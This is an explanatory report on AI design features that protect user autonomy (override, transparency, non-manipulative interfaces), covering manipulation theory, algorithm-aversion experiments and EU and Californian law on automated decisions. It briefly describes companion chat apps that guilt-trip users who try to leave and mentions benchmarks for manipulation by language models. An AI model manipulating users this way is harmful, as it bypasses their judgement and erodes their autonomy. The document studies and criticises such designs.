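# Override, transparency and non-manipulative design: product features that protect user autonomy in AI systems

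## What the three features are and what they are meant to protect

Autonomy is a person's effective capacity to govern their own life. Some features of AI products are meant to protect it by keeping users in charge of their own choices while software recommends, drafts, scores or acts on their behalf. In *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, the design researcher Kars Alfrink (2025) listed four: ways for people to override the system, information that makes its operation transparent, interfaces free of manipulation, and support for collective autonomy, roughly the capacity of a group such as a workforce or a neighbourhood to govern its common affairs. The list is one sentence in a two-page chapter of *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025), a Delft University of Technology white paper by van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues. Alfrink calls the list preliminary and gives no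 examples, so the terms need explaining.

An override is any means by which a user changes, rejects, stops, reverses or switches off what an AI system does. If a phone keyboard changes a surname to a common noun, tapping the original spelling to restore it is an override, and so is turning autocorrect off. The tap fixes one word, whereas turning autocorrect off should last until the user turns it back on. This lasting effect is called persistence, and not every override has it.

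Transparency is information that lets users know what system they are dealing with and how it reached a result. An online bookshop provides some when it labels a book "recommended because you bought a guide to Lisbon", and a helpdesk provides some when it tells users that its chat replies come from software, not an employee.

A non-manipulative interface avoids dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. EU lawmakers also use the term "deceptive design". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, the Delft philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) gives the example of a subscription that is hard to cancel, a design whose function is to lock users in. A non-manipulative version lets subscribers cancel in about the same way they signed up.

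Dark patterns often rely on defaults and friction, two ordinary design tools that aren't bad in themselves. A default is what the system does if the user chooses nothing. Friction is a deliberate extra step that slows users down, either to make them think or to discourage them. Asking users to confirm before a program deletes a photo album helps them, but asking "are you sure?" for the fourth time when they try to cancel a subscription serves the seller.

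### Authenticity and agency

Alfrink takes the idea of autonomy from the philosopher Carina Prunkl. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values, motivations and reasons are in a relevant sense their own, and not the product of manipulative or distorting influences. Agency means that the person can act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options. Machines have neither authenticity nor agency, though some, such as robot vacuum cleaners, can run without anyone steering them. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) calls this functional autonomy. Self-rule also requires the capacity to weigh reasons and resist irrational impulses.

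Prunkl drew the distinction to clear up confusion in policy documents, which use "autonomy" to mean two different things. In some, it means protection against deception and manipulation. In others, it means that humans keep their decision-making power. Measures to protect voters from online manipulation have little in common with measures that give the passenger of a driverless car authority over the car.

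Manipulation and deception undermine authenticity, as does adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want whatever is on offer. People have less agency when a biased program shuts them out of health care, surveillance restricts their basic liberties, or a system overrules them for their own good. They also have less agency when they hand so many decisions to AI that they lose the competence to make them.

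The three features can be matched to agency and authenticity, though neither Alfrink nor Prunkl does this. Override mainly serves agency, since it lets people carry out their own decision when the system has made a different one. Non-manipulative design mainly serves authenticity. Transparency serves both, because people need adequate information to form sound beliefs and need to know their options before they can take one.

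The three features do not fully cover what they are meant to protect, as adaptive preferences show. A viewer who has come to like whatever the recommender supplies will never turn it off, and their clicks would suggest satisfaction. Prunkl therefore holds that observing behaviour is not enough. She draws on the philosopher John Christman, who counts a decision as authentic only if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. Prunkl wants researchers to give users the chance to reflect and then ask whether they still endorse what they chose.

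### Two accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the disagreement changes the verdict on real products. Take an app that openly makes its user feel guilty for leaving. The user taps "delete account", and a drawing of a weeping mascot fills the screen above the words "After all we did together?" Nothing about this is subtle. The user knows that the company wants to keep them, sees that the picture is there to cause guilt, feels guilty anyway and keeps the account. (Some companion apps, chat products that play a friend or partner, answer a goodbye in much this way.)

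*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting its weak points. Influence is covert when the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was influencing them. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes options, because both of those happen in the open.

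The account works well for much of interface design. Susser and colleagues use it to judge which nudges, or deliberate changes to the setting in which people choose, are manipulative. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because shoppers can see it and it helps them think. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, because the arrangement exploits a bias without their noticing, although the benefit may justify it.

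Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out the weeping mascot. Susser and colleagues consider open guilt-tripping. They suspect that the person doing it has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed, and they argue that people can take an influence into account once they know about it. Neither reply fits the app very well, because its designers hid nothing and the user who took the guilt into account stayed because of it. A defender of the definition could answer that the user does not know everything. Perhaps the company tested thirty drawings and chose the one that kept the most users from leaving, and that hidden testing might be enough to make the app manipulative. But then the fault lies in the secrecy of the testing, and the company could remove it by disclosing the tests in small print, without changing the mascot.

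Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, looks for the fault in the influencer instead. On this account someone manipulates when two things hold:

- they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method;
- they disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first called this careless influence. It was later named the indifference view, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators take great pains. The test is whether the designers would have chosen this method even if it showed the user no reason to stay. If they picked the mascot because it keeps accounts open, they would have, and the app manipulates. A warning that deletion would erase two hundred saved recipes might keep just as many people, but it would not be manipulation if the designers chose it because users would want to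 know. So the mascot example is manipulation on Klenk's account but not on the hidden-influence account, strictly applied, because Klenk asks why the designers chose the guilt, whether or not the user noticed it.

Ordinary usage supports Klenk here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes the guilt trip among tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation. Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target sees through it, so whether a car salesman is manipulating a customer depends on how alert the customer is. That view puts part of the blame on victims. It also encourages policymakers to educate the public rather than regulate manipulators, because education is politically easier.

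Klenk's account classes a great many commercial dealings as manipulative, because sellers seldom aim to reveal reasons to buyers. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. The reply is consistent, but a measure such as the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would then need a further test to identify the manipulation worth banning. The account is also hard to apply, because users can see the mascot but not the intentions of whoever chose it. Klenk has since eased this difficulty by asking about a design's function instead of anyone's intentions. On this version, a recommender system that optimises for viewing time is manipulative if the aim of revealing reasons plays no part in explaining what it recommends, whatever its programmers intended.

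Researchers who test language models also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in extended conversations, defines it as covert, yet one of its three categories is the exploitation of emotions and psychological vulnerabilities, which can happen openly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also ties manipulation to the target's lack of full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a definition that centres on deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason and doesn't require secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats covertness as common but not necessary. A working definition that covers both the guilt screen and the hidden cases is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it.

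### Why one feature is seldom enough

The mascot example suggests that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, so disclosure alone won't always prevent it, and a transparent product still needs a separate safeguard. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that showing people the factors behind an algorithm's output can itself be manipulative, and that the indifference view explains why. A company might choose an explanation because it makes customers accept the result, without caring whether it helps them see any reason to accept it.

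Override and transparency depend on each other more directly. A driver can ignore the navigation app at any junction, but that freedom is little help if the driver doesn't know that the bridge ahead is shut. The likely result is overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Similarly, a bank can explain exactly which figures led it to reject a loan application, but if one of them is wrong, the explanation doesn't help an applicant who has no way to correct it and nobody to appeal to.

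Long use of a system can make its override less useful, because users may lose the competence to exercise it, a loss that Prunkl lists. A driver who has followed a navigation system's directions for ten years is still free to take another route, but may no longer know the town well enough to choose one.

More controls are not always better. Hardly anyone wants to approve every spelling correction. Jain (2024), in *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem*, calls the ability to decide when to decide "meta-autonomy". A default can support that ability if the user has looked at it once, accepted it and can rely on it not to change.

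### Five questions for judging a feature

Prunkl proposes assessing an AI system as a whole by asking whether its use distorts people's beliefs, motivations or decisions without warrant, and whether it limits their basic liberties or opportunities or prevents them from carrying out decisions that matter in their lives. *Asking the right questions* (2025) works at the level of the organisation and identifies different stakeholders' responsibilities. Assessing a single button, label or screen requires a simpler test.

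1. Can users find it? A control four menus down serves the few people who already know that it exists.
2. Does it last? If autocorrect comes back on after every update, users have to make the same choice again and again, and many will give up.
3. What does using it cost them? Friction belongs here, and so do fees, guilt, and the loss of useful functions that the company withholds from people who opt out.
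4. Does it change the outcome? A feedback form that nobody reads can be easy to find, permanent and free. Menus can be hollow as well: Jain points out that companies can design every option to benefit themselves, and that people rarely ask what the menu left out.
5. Do they know enough to use it well? Users need some way to tell a good result from a bad one, and some idea of what will happen if they intervene.

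An inspector can partly assess the first three by using the product. The fourth usually requires access to parts of the system that users can't see, and the fifth requires a study of actual users, because the answer depends on them as much as on the design.

### Alfrink's reservations

Before giving the list, Alfrink raises doubts about principles of this kind. The usual ones, such as transparency, accountability and human control, focus on the individual, but people's capacity to govern themselves also depends on the institutions and social norms around them. Laitinen and Sahlgren make the stronger claim that respect from other people is part of autonomy itself, and they add legal, economic, cultural and other resources as preconditions. The fourth item on Alfrink's list reflects this dependence on social conditions. An example in the white paper shows why it is needed. Workers in automated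 greenhouses wear devices that record data, and they are pushed to compete with one another by performance rankings, which would remain even if one worker could switch off their device.

Alfrink also finds the usual accounts too universal, since what people understand by autonomy varies with the setting and changes with technology. Majority norms can also dominate. Udo Pesch, who edited the white paper, gives an example from the disability literature: many assistive designs aim to let disabled people live as much like non-disabled people as possible, which imposes an idea of normal life on users who may have found their own ways to pursue what they value.

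Alfrink therefore argues that designers cannot simply derive features from abstract norms and apply them everywhere, but have to involve the people concerned. The four features come with three demands on the design process: to reflect on how AI is reshaping the idea of autonomy, to examine what specific systems do to people's autonomy, and to let those affected negotiate what they expect. The same complaint about individualism applies to the five questions above, since each concerns a user and a feature. A greenhouse could pass all five with clear explanations and a working off switch on every device, even if its workers had no say in whether management ranked them at all.

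## Letting people adjust a forecast: an experiment on override

Whether an override improves the result depends on whether the user's judgement is better than the system's. Psychologists have studied this with statistical forecasting models, which usually predict more accurately than people do. People often refuse to use such a model after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have also seen it beat a human forecaster. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion in 2015, and in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) they tested whether a limited override would reduce it.

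### The forecasting task

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real American high school seniors on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. A statistical model made its forecasts from the same facts, and the researchers told participants that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their forecasts were within 5 percentiles on average. The bonus fell by a dollar for every further 5 percentiles of error, so anyone off by more than 25 got nothing.

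Most participants had to choose in advance whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. The researchers randomly assigned these participants to three groups with different rules for using the model. One group had to accept its forecasts unchanged, another could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, and the third could replace any 10 of the 20. A fourth group did not have to choose, because they saw every forecast and could use it as much as they liked. A second experiment, with 816 online workers and a smaller bonus, tested limits on adjustments of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles.

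| What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% | not tested |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

The size of the allowance hardly mattered, and the small differences between the three online groups could easily be due to chance. People also used only part of their allowance. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5.0 on average, and those allowed 2 moved them by 1.3.

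People are also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the forecasts of another person instead of a model's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised uptake from 21% to 41% for the person's forecasts and from 46% to 69% for the model's.

### Accuracy and satisfaction

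In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more than people who couldn't. This was mainly because the chance to adjust the model persuaded more people to use it, and it was better at the task than most participants. The adjustments themselves contributed little; an adjustment limited to 2 percentiles can't change a forecast's error by more than that.

In a third experiment, 818 online workers had to use the model for their first ten forecasts. Participants who could not adjust the model's forecasts performed best. Those who could adjust them freely did significantly worse and earned about a cent less, while those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles came in between, statistically indistinguishable from either group. Both groups that could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process than the group that could not, and people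 with the limit were no less satisfied than people without it.

Participants then learned how they had done and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who relied on themselves missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, free adjusters by 20.3, users of the unaltered model by 18.2 and limited adjusters by 17.9. People had picked their own methods, so these figures don't reliably rank them. But participants offered limited adjustment did outperform those offered free adjustment instead. Adjusting the model also seems to have raised people's opinion of it. Of those who had adjusted it, 30% now chose to use it unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it that way. Part of that gap may exist because the second group had made no forecasts of their own and had never seen how large their errors would be.

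The uptake result has held up on a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. When people could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not adjust them. Charts showing how the model used each factor made no significant difference to uptake. Average errors were 128 bikes with no adjustment, 110 with limited adjustment and 100 with unlimited adjustment. The model's own average error was about 80, so even people who could adjust freely would probably have done better to use its predictions unchanged.

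However, algorithm aversion is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The preference seems to depend on the alternative to the algorithm. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, reused the student task but had participants choose between a model and another person of equal accuracy, so overconfidence in their own ability played no part. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust its recommendation, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust recommendations that were badly wrong than ones that were nearly right, and when they did adjust the badly wrong ones, they tended to change them less.

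### When an adjustment helps

Let e be the model's error (the truth minus the forecast) and let a be the user's adjustment. The remaining error is e − a, and its square is e² − 2ea + a². Over many forecasts, overrides therefore reduce the average squared error only when twice the average of ea exceeds the average of a².

Suppose the model forecasts 50 and the truth is 56, so e = 6 and the squared error is 36. If a user adds 4, the error falls to 2 and the squared error to 4, whereas subtracting 4 raises them to 10 and 100. Adjusting upward improves the forecast only if the user adds less than 12. Adding exactly 12 gives 62, which has the same squared error of 36, and adding more makes the forecast worse than the model's.

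Every adjustment adds the a² term to the error, however much the user knows. Random adjustments, which are right as often as wrong, make the average of e times a zero, so they always add error. If neither the model nor the user leans consistently high or low, adjustments reduce error only when their correlation with the model's errors exceeds half the ratio of typical adjustment size to typical error size. Adjustments half as large as the model's errors need a correlation above 0.25. Adjustments a tenth as large need only 0.05, so a tight limit protects the forecast from ignorant users, but it also stops a knowledgeable user from fixing a large mistake.

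Large mistakes are the best argument for keeping an override. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe automatic pricing that listed a textbook at $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost some small vendors up to £100,000. By the squared measure, fully correcting one error of 100 makes up for about 156 mistakes like the subtraction above. But a bad forecast for an unusual student is not obviously wrong in the way a $23 million textbook is, which may be why Sele and Chugunova's participants did not adjust the worst recommendations.

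### Buyers who overruled a stocking tool

One might expect professionals to meet the condition more often, because they have information that the model lacks. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested this at an American retailer of car parts. The retailer's tool forecast local demand and flagged weak products for removal from the shelves. The company's buyers overrode more than half of the tool's choices and kept the products. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the company honoured these overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

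The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. For products new to the market, though, they raised it by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). A new part has no sales history for the tool to learn from. But the buyers talk to the manufacturers, who know how a part is selling before any retailer does because car dealers handle most early repairs under warranty and buy directly from the manufacturers. Most of the products were mature or declining, so the tool had plenty of data and the buyers had little to add.

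*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could intervene at an earlier step by changing the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. Profit rose by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. Established products made up 97% of the range, so an unusually large number of new products can't explain the gain. People may be able to apply their knowledge better by changing an input than by overriding the algorithm's output, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

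In the *Web Appendix* to that paper, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele checked the merchants' changes against a version of the error condition that sets aside constant bias. The changes met this condition, since twice the covariance of errors and adjustments was about 4,130, while the adjustments added 2,361 of variance. The fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 97% of the net gain. Adjustment cut squared error by more than half for new products but left it almost unchanged for established ones. The merchants don't seem to have known where their changes were useful, as they overrode the forecast for 82% of high-margin established products, where this raised profit, and for 79% of low-margin ones, where it made no significant difference.

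Results elsewhere are about as mixed. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled around 147,000 business forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy. Workplace incentives may explain some useless overrides. In the theoretical model of *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), less skilled workers overrule an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, because always agreeing with it would suggest they have nothing to contribute.

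### Advice from language models

Nobody appears to have run the adjustable-forecast experiment with a language model, so whether the result carries over is still an open question. Aversion to AI advice has certainly not disappeared. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave military cadets and members of the public advice on identifying aircraft, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. (Overreliance has an experimental literature of its own.)

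The nearest study to the original design is *Think Before You Accept* (2026), in which 196 students responded to eight flawed writing suggestions from a language model. One group had to accept or reject each suggestion and write a reason, another only had to accept or reject each one, and a third could accept or reject the whole batch at once. Because every student could reject the suggestions, the study varied how much effort an override took but did not test whether offering an override increases uptake.

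There are reasons to expect a difference. People can rewrite a chatbot's draft as much as they like, so working with one is most like the free-use condition, where nobody had to decide whether to commit to the model. In that condition, people's forecasts differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 among people who never saw the model's figure. Seeing an answer first pulls people towards it, and seeing a fluent draft could well have the same effect.

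The effect of correcting a system also depends on what people correct. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people correct the boxes that a system drew around objects in photographs. They trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. The loss of trust did not appear when people adjusted a list of words that best indicated a paragraph's topic, a task on which opinions can differ. Users might therefore lose trust in a chatbot after correcting its dates but not after adjusting its tone.

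A more promising approach is to tell people when to intervene. According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues (2025) found that warnings and endorsements helped decision-makers adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases. Such cues address the merchants' poor judgement about when to adjust a forecast.

### Who gains from a small override

A vendor could use these results to sell a forecasting product. Letting users adjust a forecast by up to 2 percentiles gives them almost no influence over it, yet it raised uptake from 47% to 68%. Dietvorst and colleagues address managers who want employees and customers to use algorithms more. In their experiments, the extra uptake benefited users because the model forecast better than they did, but a vendor with a poor model has just as much reason to add an adjustment slider. Under Klenk's account, adding a slider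 purely to win acceptance would be manipulation.

People seem harder to fool with fake controls than early research suggested. *The Illusion of Control*, a study of social media feeds, found that viewers were more satisfied when controls were present, whether or not the controls did anything. But when Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 762 Americans in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, a fake "popularity" slider increased satisfaction only slightly, and only among people who used it. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

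One reply to the worry is that people may value having a say for its own sake. This fits with participants' indifference to how much they could adjust the forecast, and with the fact that those who adjusted it were happier with the process even though their changes gained them nothing. In research on human teams reviewed by Honeycutt and colleagues, people also trusted a decision more when they had some input, but their trust fell when that input was ignored. The value of having a say therefore doesn't justify a control that does nothing. In the feed experiment, there was also no sign that merely having a control they didn't use made people more satisfied.

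The reply is stronger for matters of taste. If a user tells a music service to play less jazz, there is no error to measure, and the instruction is right because it is what the user wants. A maths percentile has a true value, so an adjustment can be checked against it. For factual forecasts like this, the case for a small override depends more on the conditions under which it is offered. In the first two experiments, participants knew the model's average error and the exact limit on their changes, and they could decline to use the model. About three in ten of those offered a small adjustment did decline, and a product with a slider but no way to refuse the forecast would remove that choice.

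## A refused phone contract: explanation and human review of automated decisions

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could see the model's forecast and decide what to do with it. People who apply for a loan, a job or a phone contract usually can't, because the software that scores them belongs to another organisation. At best, they can ask that organisation to explain the result and have a person review it. EU law provides for both in some cases. In a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what an explanation must contain.

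An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as too great a risk even for that sum. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her any more than it already had.

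The company told CK very little. It sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the score showed very good credit standing, so it could not explain why the operator had turned her down.

Telling applicants that their data were given "equal weighting" explains little about a decision. Suppose a company gives each applicant a score out of 100 for age, sex, address and length of residence, averages the four scores and rejects anyone below 60. An applicant with 80, 70, 60 and 20 averages 57.5 and fails, while another with 90 for everything passes. The company weighted the data equally in both cases. The first applicant needs to know which factor brought the score down and whether the company had the right facts about it.

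In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, and the decision became final. The company still disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to do so because it thought the company had already said enough. CK then took the city to court, and in 2022 that court asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won. Its answer didn't end her case, because the CJEU only interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court.

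### What a usable explanation contains

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had said that CK should receive the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also said the company should give her a list of scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

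The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and the company must give one even if its system is complicated.

A formula therefore isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step in the calculation. People need the explanation so that they can state their view of the decision and contest it, and most people can't do that with a page of algebra. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the invented applicant, the explanation could say that three years at the same address would have earned ten more points for length of residence, bringing the average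 up to 60.

This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). It is easy to read and sometimes shows people what to do next. It is also selective, because most refusals could be reversed in several ways, and a company could mention length of residence while leaving out a factor that would embarrass it.

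CK also can't easily test whether such a statement is true. The Vienna court had worried about this, because a right to information is of little use if the company can send false information. The CJEU only partly resolved the problem. People can see the data held about them and check that it is correct, and if the company's real assessment differed from the one it showed CK, it has to explain the real one. But the judgment doesn't entitle her to everything she would need to rerun the calculation. An expert or a consumer group might well find the formula more useful than the plain-language version, but the ruling gives them no general right to it.

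The CJEU was firmer on trade secrets. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of comparison scores. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case. Companies can still raise the legitimate worry that competitors could copy a disclosed model or applicants could game it, but they no longer decide for themselves whether it justifies withholding the information.

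### Which decisions Article 22 covers

The right to an explanation is tied to Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions about individuals. Whether someone is protected depends on the answers to several questions.

1. Is there a decision about the person? This can include the result of profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.
2. Is it based solely on automated processing? Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that a token human gesture doesn't change the answer. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to alter the decision.
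3. Does it have legal effects, or affect the person to a similar degree? The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.
4. Does an exception apply? An organisation may take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.
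5. What can the person then do? Under the contract and consent exceptions, they can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law has to supply the safeguards.

Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health.

On the first question, credit agencies used to be able to argue that they only produced a score and the lender made the decision. SCHUFA, a credit agency, argued this after it supplied a poor score for a German applicant who was then refused a loan. The CJEU rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. According to the National Law Review, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

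Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments behind this. The first is that the German court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The second is that applicants would face a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. They would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell them.

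The judgment closed this gap for lenders who follow the score almost mechanically. A lender who seriously weighs the score against other evidence may still fall outside Article 22, and so may the agency that supplied it. Applicants can't see which kind of lender they have, so they may have to go to court to find out whether they have the right.

### The digital omnibus

Article 22 still has its original wording, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it as part of the "digital omnibus". *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the omnibus as a package to cut businesses' compliance costs by amending the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. Under the proposal, Article 22 would list the conditions under which organisations may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. An automated decision could also count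 as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal gave up a prohibition with limited exceptions.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted the first change more than the second. The Council's April *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) kept the prohibition and its exceptions, but added a recital (an explanatory passage in the law's preamble) under which an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if the decision could be made another way. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) restored the "right not to be subject" to such decisions and kept the rights to human intervention and challenge.

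The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament was expected to settle its own in February. Final negotiations can start only after that. If the final text keeps the reading of "necessary", a phone company will find it easier to justify automated credit checks on people like CK, who will then rely more on being able to contest the result.

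### Oversight and explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR mostly helps people after a decision. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies earlier, to the design of the system. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include those used to assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide on public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output and decide not to use them in a given case. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar control.

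The article also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. A separate article requires the organisation using the system, called the deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. All of these powers belong to the deployer's staff, so an applicant in CK's position cannot use them and benefits only if an employee does.

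Article 86 gives people a direct right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring, and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It holds even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 leaves out. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

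The article may not have helped CK, because it refers to a decision that the deployer takes. If a credit agency runs the system and a phone company makes the decision, each could say the other is responsible, much as SCHUFA said of the banks. A simple formula written by hand may also not count as an AI system under the Act, whereas the GDPR applies whatever the technology.

The omnibus has also affected the date for Article 14, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The part of the package that amends the AI Act moved faster than the rest, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* says obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already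 need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The Commission's proposal postponed the sections that classify high-risk systems and set requirements for them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it still formally applies from 2 August 2026. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is among the postponed rules, so a deployer could plausibly refuse requests until December 2027.

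### California's opt-out

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. Significant decisions are decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care.

Before using the technology, a business must tell people what it is for and how it works. People can then opt out, a right the GDPR doesn't offer in this form. They can later ask how the technology processed their information and what part its output played in the decision. The business may withhold trade secrets without first showing them to a regulator or court, so Californians are less protected than CK on this point.

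The opt-out has large exceptions. A business doesn't have to offer it if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Employers and colleges can also avoid it for some decisions about hiring, admission, work allocation and pay, if the technology works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The rules cover only technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

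That test defines human involvement more exactly than the text of Article 22 does. It still gives businesses a reason to have a person review the decision, since doing so removes the notice, the opt-out and the access right. CK might have gained little in California, because a phone contract isn't clearly a financial service and the state's privacy law exempts much of the credit reporting that federal law regulates.

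### Do reviewers catch the errors?

All these laws assume that a human reviewer makes a difference. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argued that this assumption is mostly false. People generally can't do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell which is which. Green also argued that oversight makes matters worse by giving governments an excuse to adopt flawed algorithms and shifting the blame for mistakes onto the employee who approved the result.

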